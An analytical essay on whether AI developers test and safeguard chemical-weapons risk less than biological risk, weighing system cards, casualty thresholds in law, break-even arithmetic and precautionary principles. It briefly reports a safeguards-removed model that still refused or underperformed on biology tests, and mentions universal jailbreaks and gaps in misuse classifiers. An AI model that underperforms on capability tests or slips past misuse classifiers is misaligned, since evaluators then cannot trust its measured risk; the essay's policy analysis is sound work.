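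"Casualties" can mean deaths alone or both deaths and injuries. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and injured thousands more, so Anthropic probably means deaths. If so, Halabja is the only recorded chemical attack that killed that many. If the company means everyone killed or injured, Ypres in 1915, Bolimów and Ghouta also qualify, as does the Tokyo subway attack if all of the roughly 5,800 people who received victims' benefits are counted.

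The same imbalance appears in the Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026. A table summarising tests of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" lists a trial on planning a biological weapon, a review by biosecurity specialists, two sets of virology tests, and questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and similar subjects. None of these tests concerns chemical weapons. The two organisations Anthropic names as advisers on these threats are Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

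Anthropic makes a single CB-1 judgement for both chemistry and biology, so biological results can trigger chemical safeguards. This gives some protection in chemistry without anyone having to prove a chemical danger. But if a model improved much faster at chemistry than at biology, the tests might not reveal it.

### A split among three chemists

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for general use. Of the three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1, two gave it a score of 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and found it as helpful as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

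The median chemistry score was therefore 3, compared with the biologists' median of 2, and the mean chemistry score was 2. One more rating could considerably change the chemistry median or mean. But if the two higher scores are right, the model may be at least as useful to someone working on chemical weapons as to someone working on biological ones, and the biology results would be a poor substitute for chemical tests.

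Anthropic doesn't explain the split. The three experts may have worked on different scenarios, or the third may have already known enough that the model added little. The company used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. That version still sometimes refused requests or underperformed on biology tasks, and if it did the same on chemistry tasks, that could have lowered a score.

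The table compares the tests and safeguards described in the two cards.

| | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** | | |
| Expert reviewers | More than a dozen | Two |
| Trials with non-specialists in weapons | Two | None |
| Automated risk tests | Five | None |
| Safeguards | Real-time blocking classifiers | Monitoring, and blocking of selected content |
| **Mythos 5.1, September 2026** | | |
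| Expert reviewers | A panel with a median score of 2 | Three, with scores of 3, 3 and 0 |
| Automated risk tests | Six | None |
| Change in safeguards | Kept the wider limits introduced with Mythos 5 | None described |

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also paired five biologists with specialists in using AI models and asked them to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Its science fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, but the card doesn't indicate whether any of them chose a chemical agent.

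Anthropic lists an automated organic chemistry benchmark in the card's section on useful capabilities and reports that Mythos 5.1 did well on it. A test of ordinary chemistry doesn't show whether a model could help with a weapon, but the same is true of some of the biology tests. Anthropic counts the RNA design task as a risk test even though it calls the task "necessary but insufficient" evidence of the ability to design dangerous sequences.

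### What the safeguards block

Anthropic's written policy gives both domains the same protection. For CB-1, the policy is to apply the ASL-3 safeguards, including the classifiers. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the ASL-3 standard as mainly about chemical and biological weapons, but it discussed only biological evidence in explaining how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and even a long laboratory trial left the risk ambiguous.

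Anthropic's classifiers restrict dual-use material, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, much more in biology than in chemistry. For chemistry, the April card describes general monitoring and the blocking of "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content". For biology, Anthropic has restricted dual-use research as well since Mythos 5, which blocks some material that legitimate researchers need. Vetted life scientists can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

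Anthropic's response to a failure of its classifiers also concentrated on biology. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges between the company's models and about 50,000 people who gave feedback on those models. Anthropic later used another model to search everything those people had written for harmful biological content. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web does not mention a search for chemical content.

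A similar gap appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which describes attempts to misuse Claude over the previous eight months. Its seven categories include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Anthropic may simply have found no chemical cases worth reporting.

### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic says it puts biological risks ahead of chemical ones because a biological attack could cause more casualties, while a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks. It also argued in February that AI could lower the barriers to biological weapons by supplying missing knowledge and skill.

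The point about knowledge doesn't distinguish biology from chemistry very well, since it was also Anthropic's reason for grouping them together. Knowledge may still limit biology more than it limits chemistry, but the report doesn't compare the two.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic calculates in the August Risk Report that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It treats a 1-in-50 chance per decade as a high estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons, which Mowshowitz thinks may be too low. He describes no similar calculation for chemical weapons, but he agrees with giving biological weapons priority. He calls a chemical attack "terrible but a much smaller threat", along with any biological attack that doesn't keep spreading.

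These are reasons to put more effort into biology, but they don't explain the particular choices. Neither system card gives a reason for using two or three chemists rather than ten, for having no automated test of chemical weapons capability, or for restricting dual-use research more widely in biology than in chemistry. One possible reason for the narrower restrictions in chemistry is that many toxic chemicals have industrial uses, so a broad block might turn away many ordinary chemists, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument in either card.

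### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, also puts biological and chemical capability in a single category. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The higher "Critical" level covers helping experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, and the framework's example is a biological agent. A model can also reach "Critical" by carrying out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, but the framework has no equivalent route for chemical threats.

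OpenAI openly uses biological tests to represent both chemical and biological capability. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an article in an open-source intelligence newsletter, notes that OpenAI uses biological results as its indicators for both levels. The framework's one-sentence reason is that biological threats are potentially more severe. That explains why OpenAI builds biological tests first, but not why a biology score should indicate how much a model could help with a chemical weapon. The 2025 system card for GPT-5 follows this approach, with tests on virology, laboratory protocols and other biological work.

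A chemical attack could more easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm than Anthropic's CB-2. The 2025 OpenAI framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Halabja clearly meets the casualty criterion, and Ghouta may, depending on how many of its 5,935 injured were gravely hurt. OpenAI could therefore regard a chemical attack on that scale as severe, even though it tests its models mainly for biological capability.

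Google DeepMind uses one threshold for all four CBRN domains. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". This threshold is closer to the expected-harm rule than to a worst-case rule, so a chemical attack could count for more if it were easier to carry out. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 included a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions among mostly biological tests.

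Developers can test chemical and biological capability more evenly. Amazon did this in the study by Gupta and colleagues, which tested directly for chemical uplift but did not confirm any.

### Casualty thresholds in law

California's SB 53 treats chemical and biological weapons alike. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and the developer's model must contribute materially to the harm. One way a model can contribute is by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

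The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold, the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the amended threshold is probably also more than 50 people.

Anthropic's version of the figure is narrower because it counts only deaths. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, describes large-scale harm as "including but not limited to" more than 50 fatalities in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic quotes this definition in its April card. The words "not limited to" leave room for other harms, but leaving injuries out of the figure makes a large difference for chemical weapons, because gas usually injures many more people than it kills.

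The table applies the three figures to attacks described earlier. It covers only the size of the attacks, since none of them involved an AI model.

| Attack | More than 50 deaths | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | At least 100 killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres 1915, Bolimów, Halabja, Ghouta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sardasht, Goktapa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ypres 1917, Armentières | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
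| Khan Shaykhun | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Douma | Not on the minimum count of 43 | If at least 8 injuries were serious | If at least 57 were |
| Shanakhseh | No | If at least 23 injuries were serious | If at least 72 were |
| Tokyo | No | Yes, narrowly | Only if moderate illness counts |
| Matsumoto | No | If admission to hospital counts as serious | No |

Neither of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks meets the 50-death test, but the Tokyo attack meets California's test and the Matsumoto attack might. They are the only attacks in the table by a private group, the kind of attacker that developers worry about most. Counting only deaths would therefore exclude the cases most relevant to AI misuse.

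Most chemical attacks are too small to meet any of these thresholds. The Syrian Network for Human Rights recorded 222 attacks, of which at most a handful killed more than 50 people. California's figure also applies to a single incident. Chlorine killed at least 188 people in Syria, but mostly in attacks that would individually fall short. The single-incident limit matters because Anthropic expects a chemical catastrophe to consist of many smaller attacks, and such a campaign might never include an incident large enough to meet the legal definition.

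The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no casualty figure. Developers who sign it agree to assess four kinds of systemic risk, including the risk that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Unusually, the code mentions accidents, so a release like the one at Bhopal could be relevant even if it was unintended.

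None of the three sets of rules allows weaker precautions for chemical weapons than for biological ones. But as Anthropic describes them, the rules require developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and developers largely decide which tests to run. A company that employed two chemists and a dozen biologists could therefore probably comply. Legislators could also treat the two kinds of weapon separately in future, as Anthropic's proposal for legislation does.

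### Is chemical risk under-tested?

In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board published its final report on artificial intelligence. According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, the report's main finding was optimistic. The group thought AI could help the OPCW verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, sort through governments' declarations about their chemicals, and corroborate reports of attacks.

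The article also treats the report as the first acknowledgement at treaty level that biological tests miss chemical dangers, but it quotes no such passage from the OPCW. It relies instead on what it calls independent commentary on the report, which its own source list dates to November 2025, four months before the report came out. Biological tests may miss chemical dangers, but the article doesn't show that the OPCW said so.

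Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents show that both companies rely heavily on biological tests. The article argues that this works only while a model's biological and chemical abilities rise together.

Researchers outside the main developers have built chemical tests. WMDP, a widely used set of questions about weapons of mass destruction, includes a chemistry section. Experts scored 43.3% on that section, and a 2025 risk framework used their score as a chemical threshold. ChemSafetyBench has more than 30,000 prompts on the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals, and SOSBench includes chemistry among six hazardous scientific fields. By comparison, a 2025 study by the think tank RAND tested 27 leading models on eight sets of questions, all chosen to measure biological knowledge.

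These chemical tests mostly measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it, or refuses to discuss it. *Mind the Chemical Gap* calls for a different kind of test, in which a model would search trade records, satellite images and other public material for signs of a secret weapons programme. Such a test could be useful to the OPCW, but it wouldn't show whether a model could help an attacker. The article expresses high confidence that chemical risk is under-measured, but only low to moderate confidence that such a test would help defenders.

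The more serious gap in the evidence on uplift is that chemistry has had no trials like those in biology. A trial comparing people who had a model's help with people who had only the internet would provide much better evidence than three experts' conflicting scores. If it found little uplift, as Gupta and colleagues did, the case for lighter chemical safeguards would rest on that measurement as well as on the smaller toll of past attacks.

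## Whether a lower ceiling justifies a lower bar

The best case for a lower bar for chemical safeguards starts with the drawbacks of safeguards. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents will also block some from toxicologists, pesticide chemists and emergency doctors. An expert who spends a week on chemical tests can't spend that week on biological ones. If the worst chemical attack would kill thousands of people and the worst epidemic would kill millions, the same safeguard prevents far more harm in biology, so a developer can reasonably block more legitimate questions and use more of its experts' time there.

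Mistakes about chemical weapons are also easier to correct than mistakes about biological ones. If a developer took too little precaution and someone killed 3,000 people in a chemical attack with a model's help, most of the deaths would come within days, and developers and governments could tighten their rules before the next attempt. An epidemic may still be growing when investigators find its cause. Someone who accepts this reasoning could wait for firm evidence of uplift in chemistry while acting on much weaker evidence in biology.

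### A rule for deciding

A simple decision rule makes the argument more precise. A developer should apply a safeguard when

p × h > c

Here p is the probability of an attack that the safeguard would prevent, h is the number of deaths in that attack, and c is the cost of the safeguard, expressed as an equivalent number of lives. Dividing both sides by h gives the break-even probability, c ÷ h, and the safeguard is worth having if p is higher.

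The table gives break-even probabilities for two safeguards, one that does as much harm as losing 100 lives and one that does as much as losing 10. These two harm figures and the epidemic's death toll are invented.

| Deaths in the attack | Comparison | Break-even probability at a cost of 100 lives | Break-even probability at a cost of 10 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The Tokyo subway attack | Never worth it | 77% |
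| 1,144 | The minimum for Ghouta | 8.7% | 0.87% |
| 5,000 | The top of the usual range for Halabja | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | Ten times that | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 150,000 | The figure derived from the United Nations' bomber comparison | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| 5 million | An invented epidemic | 0.002% | 0.0002% |

A safeguard that leads to 100 deaths is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing an attack that would kill 5,000 people. For an epidemic that would kill 5 million, the threshold is 0.002%, a thousand times lower. Chemical attacks are probably easier to carry out than biological ones, and if they were ten times as likely, the gap would narrow from a thousandfold to a hundredfold.

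Nobody knows p for either kind of attack, but a rough range may be enough. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when regulators can estimate a range for what they don't know. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having anywhere in that range. If p were between 0.01% and 1% for both kinds of attack, the 100-life safeguard would always be worthwhile against the epidemic and never against the 5,000-death chemical attack. If the range ran up to 5%, break-even analysis would no longer settle whether the safeguard was worthwhile against the chemical attack.

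### Two precautionary principles

Some risks may be too severe for this kind of arithmetic. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve strict precaution for harm that spreads through a whole system and could end in what they call ruin, such as human extinction. They would require anyone proposing an action with a suspected risk of ruin to show with near certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

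Their argument rests partly on repetition. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that takes that chance 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, from which it can't recover. They also treat permanent harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, so the decision rule would favour the safeguard whatever its finite cost.

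In a more principled version of the bounded-harm argument, a chemical attack differs from a pandemic in kind as well as in size. Taleb and colleagues use nuclear energy as their example of a danger that can be large but stays local. Chemical weapons seem to belong in the same group, so chemical safeguards would be a matter for cost-benefit analysis.

The principle can justify treating the very worst biological threats as a special case, but it doesn't settle how much precaution chemical weapons need. For local harms in which rare extreme events cause much of the damage, Taleb and colleagues still call for "rigorous risk management". COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming close to ruin in their sense, so many biological weapons would also fall outside the strict principle. And if a model had any real chance of helping to cause human extinction, the principle would forbid its release,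 which goes much further than adding classifiers.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, offers a rival principle that doesn't depend on whether the harm spreads. He argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much catastrophic losses matter, even unlikely ones. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. All three reasons could apply to a nerve agent attack on a city.

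In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule of always eliminating the worst case, whatever else is lost, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive in special conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In his 2024 article, he says that whether to eliminate the worst case should depend heavily on how much worse it is than other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by guarding against it. He also thinks two standard examples in this debate, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

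Sunstein's two questions lead to different conclusions for chemical weapons. The worst case is less bad than a pandemic, which favours less precaution. But a narrow block on instructions for making nerve agents would hinder legitimate users very little, which favours having one. His approach could therefore support light restrictions on dual-use chemistry and strict ones on the most dangerous content.

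In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) adds a separate principle for irreversible harm. He argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. An AI developer could do something similar by testing a model's chemical capability before publishing its weights, the files needed to run it, because published weights can't be recalled.

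### The worst attack so far and the worst possible attack

The second premise concerns the largest toll on record, which may not be the largest possible. Studies of terrorism, wars and epidemics suggest how misleading such a record can be.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, examined whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007, which records 2,749 deaths in New York. The next deadliest attack, a truck bombing in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. They removed the New York attack and used the remaining data to estimate how likely an attack of that size was.

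They concentrated on attacks that killed at least ten people, of which there were 994. The tolls of these attacks roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which large events become rarer at a steady rate but never negligibly rare. In their simplest version, the chance that one of these attacks kills at least x people is

(x ÷ 10)^−1.4

For 2,749 deaths, this gives a probability of about 0.04% per attack, or one in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, the chance of at least one on that scale is about 32%. The full method repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamplings of the data and tries two other curves that make very large attacks rarer. The estimates range from 11% to 35%.

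Clauset and Woodard got a similar result using only attacks from before September 2001. An analyst in 2000 who treated the worst attack so far as a limit would have been badly wrong, and the data available then already gave reason to doubt that limit.

Their estimate for chemical and biological weapons is more reassuring. It puts the chance that such weapons would have caused an attack of that size over the forty years at 2.3% (90% interval 0% to 8.5%). Unconventional weapons produce a larger share of very deadly attacks than guns or bombs do, but chemical and biological attacks were rare at every size. The estimate combines the two kinds of weapon and rests on few cases. It also isn't comparable with the 2% in the table above, because it covers every such attack in the world, while p covers only attacks that one safeguard would prevent.

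Other statisticians disputed the method. Paddock's introduction to the published debate, *Editorial* (2013), reports that they questioned how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another. One response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also raised a problem with predicting rare events from past history alone.

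The harm from a chemical release has a physical limit, which Clauset and Woodard's curves do not include. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) developed a method for harms with a limit in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. No war can kill more people than are alive, but that limit is so far above any recorded toll that the data look as though no limit exists. They rescaled the data with a formula that moves the limit to infinity, fitted a standard curve for extreme events, and then converted the result back to find the average toll the curve implies.

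They applied this to 565 conflicts over two thousand years. After adjusting for world population growth, they found that the recorded wars with at least 145,000 victims averaged 17.7 million each. They estimated the true average at 36.9 million, about twice as high, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst wars.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did the same for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the recorded average was 13.9 million deaths, but they estimated the average at 20.1 million. They concluded that the distribution of deaths is extremely "fat-tailed", meaning the few largest epidemics dominate the total.

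Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that conclusion premature. A log-normal curve, on which extreme epidemics are somewhat rarer, fits the data equally well. When he generated artificial epidemics from such a curve, they passed the same tests for a fat tail. Even so, with tolls limited to the world's population, his published figures for this curve imply an average of more than 10 million deaths per epidemic, over twice the average of 4.9 million in the data.

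These studies make it unsafe to treat 5,000 deaths as the most a chemical attack could cause, but they don't show how much higher the ceiling is. Cirillo and Taleb suggest that their method could apply to other harms with a physical limit. The method needs that limit as an input, though, and published estimates for a chemical attack disagree widely. Past chemical attacks are also too varied to be a good sample.

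A higher ceiling mainly affects how much evidence should trigger safeguards. With a ceiling of 150,000 deaths, the break-even probability in the table falls from 2% to 0.07%, so much weaker evidence would justify the same precaution. But 0.07% is still more than 30 times the break-even probability for the hypothetical epidemic, and the record probably understates the worst epidemics too. The objection is a good reason to take more precaution with chemical weapons, but not to rank them equally with contagious ones.

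### One model, many attackers

The first premise limits the harm from a single release, but one AI model could help many people carry out attacks. Twenty attacks that each killed 5,000 people would kill 100,000. A worst-case rule applied to one attack at a time would leave out that total, so the objection also counts against the fourth premise, that precaution should follow the worst case.

More attacks also make an exceptionally bad one more likely. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of at least one terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September over a decade with about 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide. The chance rose to 19–46% with 2,000 attacks a year and 64–94% with 10,000. An AI system that made chemical attacks more common could therefore increase the risk of a very large one, even if it did not make the typical attack deadlier.

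In the decision rule, more attackers means a higher p. Suppose a model gives each would-be attacker an extra 0.1% chance of killing 5,000 people. The safeguard that results in 100 deaths would then be worthwhile if more than 20 people tried. This is a generous assumption about what attackers can achieve, since Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks killed about twenty people in total.

The same model could also help many biological attackers, so the number of users narrows the gap between chemical and biological harm only if more people would attempt chemical attacks or more of them would succeed. Both are plausible, because chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to make. Anthropic argues that a series of smaller attacks would give the authorities chances to intervene. A company that runs a model on its own servers could also tighten its safeguards after the first attack. Both defences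 are weaker when people have downloaded the model and can run it privately.

Someone who poisoned chosen victims one at a time over several months would never come near the casualty ceiling, and investigators might not connect the deaths. A limit on the worst possible attack does not justify giving that person more help.

This objection mainly concerns how strong safeguards should be, especially against failures that help many people at once. An occasional harmful answer helps one user, but a universal jailbreak that spreads online, or a stolen copy of the model, could help everyone who gets hold of it.

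### Drawing the line at contagion

The third premise, that contagious agents have no comparable limit, supports stricter rules for contagious agents rather than for biology as a whole. But developers usually write rules for whole subjects. A rule that sets stronger safeguards for all of biology than for all of chemistry applies them to anthrax and ricin, although neither is normally contagious.

In their *Time* essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) instead group chemical weapons with improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people. They argue that each needs its own safety tests because the technical steps for developing any of these differ from those for a pandemic virus. They don't conclude that the non-contagious threats deserve less protection.

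Anyone who relaxed the safeguards on chemical weapons because their harm is bounded would have to relax those on anthrax too, or else grade every agent, chemical or biological, by how much harm it could do. Under that grading, anthrax would have stricter safeguards than sarin, and sarin stricter ones than tear gas.

There is a practical case for keeping the broader categories. A classifier can probably recognise a question about growing bacteria more easily than it can tell whether the bacteria could cause an epidemic. Some laboratory skills also carry over from one germ to another, so help with a non-contagious agent could give practice to somebody planning to release a contagious one. A strict rule for all of biology may be a reasonable approximation, even though it is stricter on some agents than the bounded-harm argument requires.

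Where the line is drawn affects how broad safeguards should be. A line based on contagion might allow more answers about toxins and non-contagious germs, while one based on potential harm would restrict the deadliest chemicals and leave much of ordinary microbiology unrestricted. Neither would justify less caution about an agent simply because it is a chemical.

### A few thousand deaths may be enough

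The fourth premise also faces a simpler objection. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history, and that may be reason enough for full safeguards even if an epidemic could kill a thousand times as many. The decision rule supports this view, because the case for a chemical safeguard depends only on the probability of a chemical attack, its toll and the cost of the safeguard.

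If the safeguard's burden is equivalent to losing 10 lives instead of 100, the break-even probability for a 5,000-death attack falls from 2% to 0.2%. Some chemical safeguards probably impose little burden. A company that already runs classifiers for biology can add a narrow chemical category without building a new system, and few legitimate users need instructions for making a nerve agent. Broad restrictions on dual-use chemistry would impose a much larger burden.

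Societies also guard heavily against other dangers with limited tolls. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear energy from their strict principle but still insist that decisions about it need careful analysis that the public can trust. Hersman and Nelson write that "lesser" threats could kill many people and devastate communities. They call for a "fundamental rebalancing" towards more probable dangers but do not estimate how probable any of them is.

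The best reply is that developers have a limited number of experts. Suppose a week of biological testing reduces the chance of a 5-million-death epidemic by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 50 lives on average. A week of chemical testing would have to reduce the chance of a 5,000-death attack by one percentage point to save as many. When two kinds of work need the same experts, the size of the worst case is a legitimate reason to put one first.

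That reply weakens as the imbalance grows. The first few experts on a subject usually find more than the last few, so a company with a dozen biologists and two chemists might learn more from a third chemist than from a thirteenth biologist. The reply also doesn't apply to safeguards that take little expert time. A lower ceiling is therefore a better reason to put more effort into biological testing than to leave out chemical safeguards of this kind.

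### New and more toxic agents

The first premise is that physical limits cap the toll from a given quantity of poison. AI could raise that cap by helping to find chemicals that kill in smaller doses. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that software for designing medicines proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

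The researchers made none of these chemicals, so the predictions about the new ones were untested. The article still drew wide attention to the misuse of AI in chemistry, and the OPCW's scientific advisers later set up the working group on AI that reported in March 2026. The agents used from Ypres to Ukraine all predate this kind of software, so the experiment is not evidence that AI has already made attacks deadlier.

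An attacker who could predict a chemical's toxicity would still have to make it, keep it stable and get it to the victims. Dissemination already limits the harm from existing agents much more than toxicity does, so a new agent ten times as toxic might not kill ten times as many people.

Even if a more toxic agent killed ten times as many people, it would not spread like a disease. The ceiling would rise from 5,000 deaths to 50,000, and the break-even probability would fall from 2% to 0.2%, still a hundred times the figure for the hypothetical epidemic. More toxic agents therefore weaken the claim that the ceiling is low, but not the claim that a ceiling exists.

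Novel agents matter most in deciding how broad safeguards should be. A filter built around a list of known chemical weapons could miss a new one, and a test of whether a model recognises dangerous chemicals wouldn't show whether it could help someone make or improve them. Anthropic's thresholds leave a similar gap if read literally. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, so a new nerve agent that could kill 50,000 people would meet neither definition.

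### What a death toll leaves out

The second premise and the break-even figures count only deaths. Clauset and Woodard also measure attacks by deaths, but note that their method could use injuries, economic cost or political impact if someone could quantify them. Including these harms would raise h and lower the probability needed to justify a safeguard.

Counting lasting injuries could greatly lower the break-even probability. In Iran's war with Iraq, gas appears to have left about nine survivors with long-term illness for each person it killed, based on the available figures. If a lasting illness counts as a tenth of a death, an attack with that pattern does nearly twice the harm of its deaths alone, and the break-even probability falls from 2% to about 1.1%. If it counts as half a death, the harm is 5.5 times that of the deaths alone, and the probability falls to about 0.4%.

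Counting lasting injury would also raise the estimated harm from biological attacks, because epidemics leave survivors with lasting illness too. It would narrow the gap between the two only if chemical weapons cause more lasting injury per death than epidemics do. Mustard gas may well, but the long-term effects of sarin on most survivors in Japan are much less clear.

Fear, like that of the Syrians who no longer felt safe in their basements, is harder to include in the comparison. But an epidemic would also frighten people, and for much longer, so fear isn't a clear reason to apply the same precautions to chemical and biological weapons.

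Damage to the ban on chemical weapons is a different kind of harm because it makes later attacks more likely. Governments that see others use gas without being punished may be more willing to use it themselves. An attack by a private group might instead strengthen the ban. Japan outlawed the possession of sarin after Aum's attacks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect two years after the Tokyo attack, though governments had negotiated it before then. Damage to the ban is therefore a stronger reason to worry about governments than about the individuals and small groups that AI developers focus on.

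These harms all affect how much evidence should trigger safeguards, but none has an agreed value in lives, so a developer could use them to justify almost any figure. A clearer approach is to count serious injuries alongside deaths, as California's law does, and to consider fear and damage to the ban separately.

### Chemical misuse as a warning

The fourth premise treats chemical and biological risks as separate, but the same person might pursue both. Hersman and Nelson argue that somebody who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". They write that developers will miss these earlier signs if safety systems react only to the most extreme threats. If they are right, part of the value of catching chemical misuse is that it may prevent a later biological attack.

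The possibility that attackers move from chemicals to germs could matter a great deal in the decision rule. If one in every 1,000 chemical plots a developer stopped would have led to an epidemic that killed 5 million people, stopping a plot would save an average of 5,000 lives from the epidemic alone, as many as the chemical attack itself might kill. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and Hersman and Nelson offer no evidence of how often attackers make this move.

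The best-known case went in the other direction, since Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax before its sarin attacks. Its history still supports the more general point that a group seeking one kind of weapon may also seek the other. Someone who had noticed either its chemical or its biological work in time might have discovered the other.

Hersman and Nelson also think that developers focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect governments and organised groups. They propose partnerships between officials with classified intelligence and companies with information about their users to look for threats. A company might see a suspicious series of questions without knowing that the person asking them is already under investigation, and the investigators might not know about the questions.

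But monitoring would produce many false alarms. If one chemistry user in a million were planning an attack, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent user in a thousand, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. Investigating them would take staff time and intrude on their privacy. Combining several signals could reduce false alarms, but it would require companies to keep more information about what people ask.

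The case for an early warning therefore affects how widely a developer should monitor more than how widely it should block. A developer could answer most questions about toxic chemicals and still review an account that combined them with signs of violent intent. Blocking every such question might make the warning less useful, because someone who got no answers could move to a model that nobody monitors.
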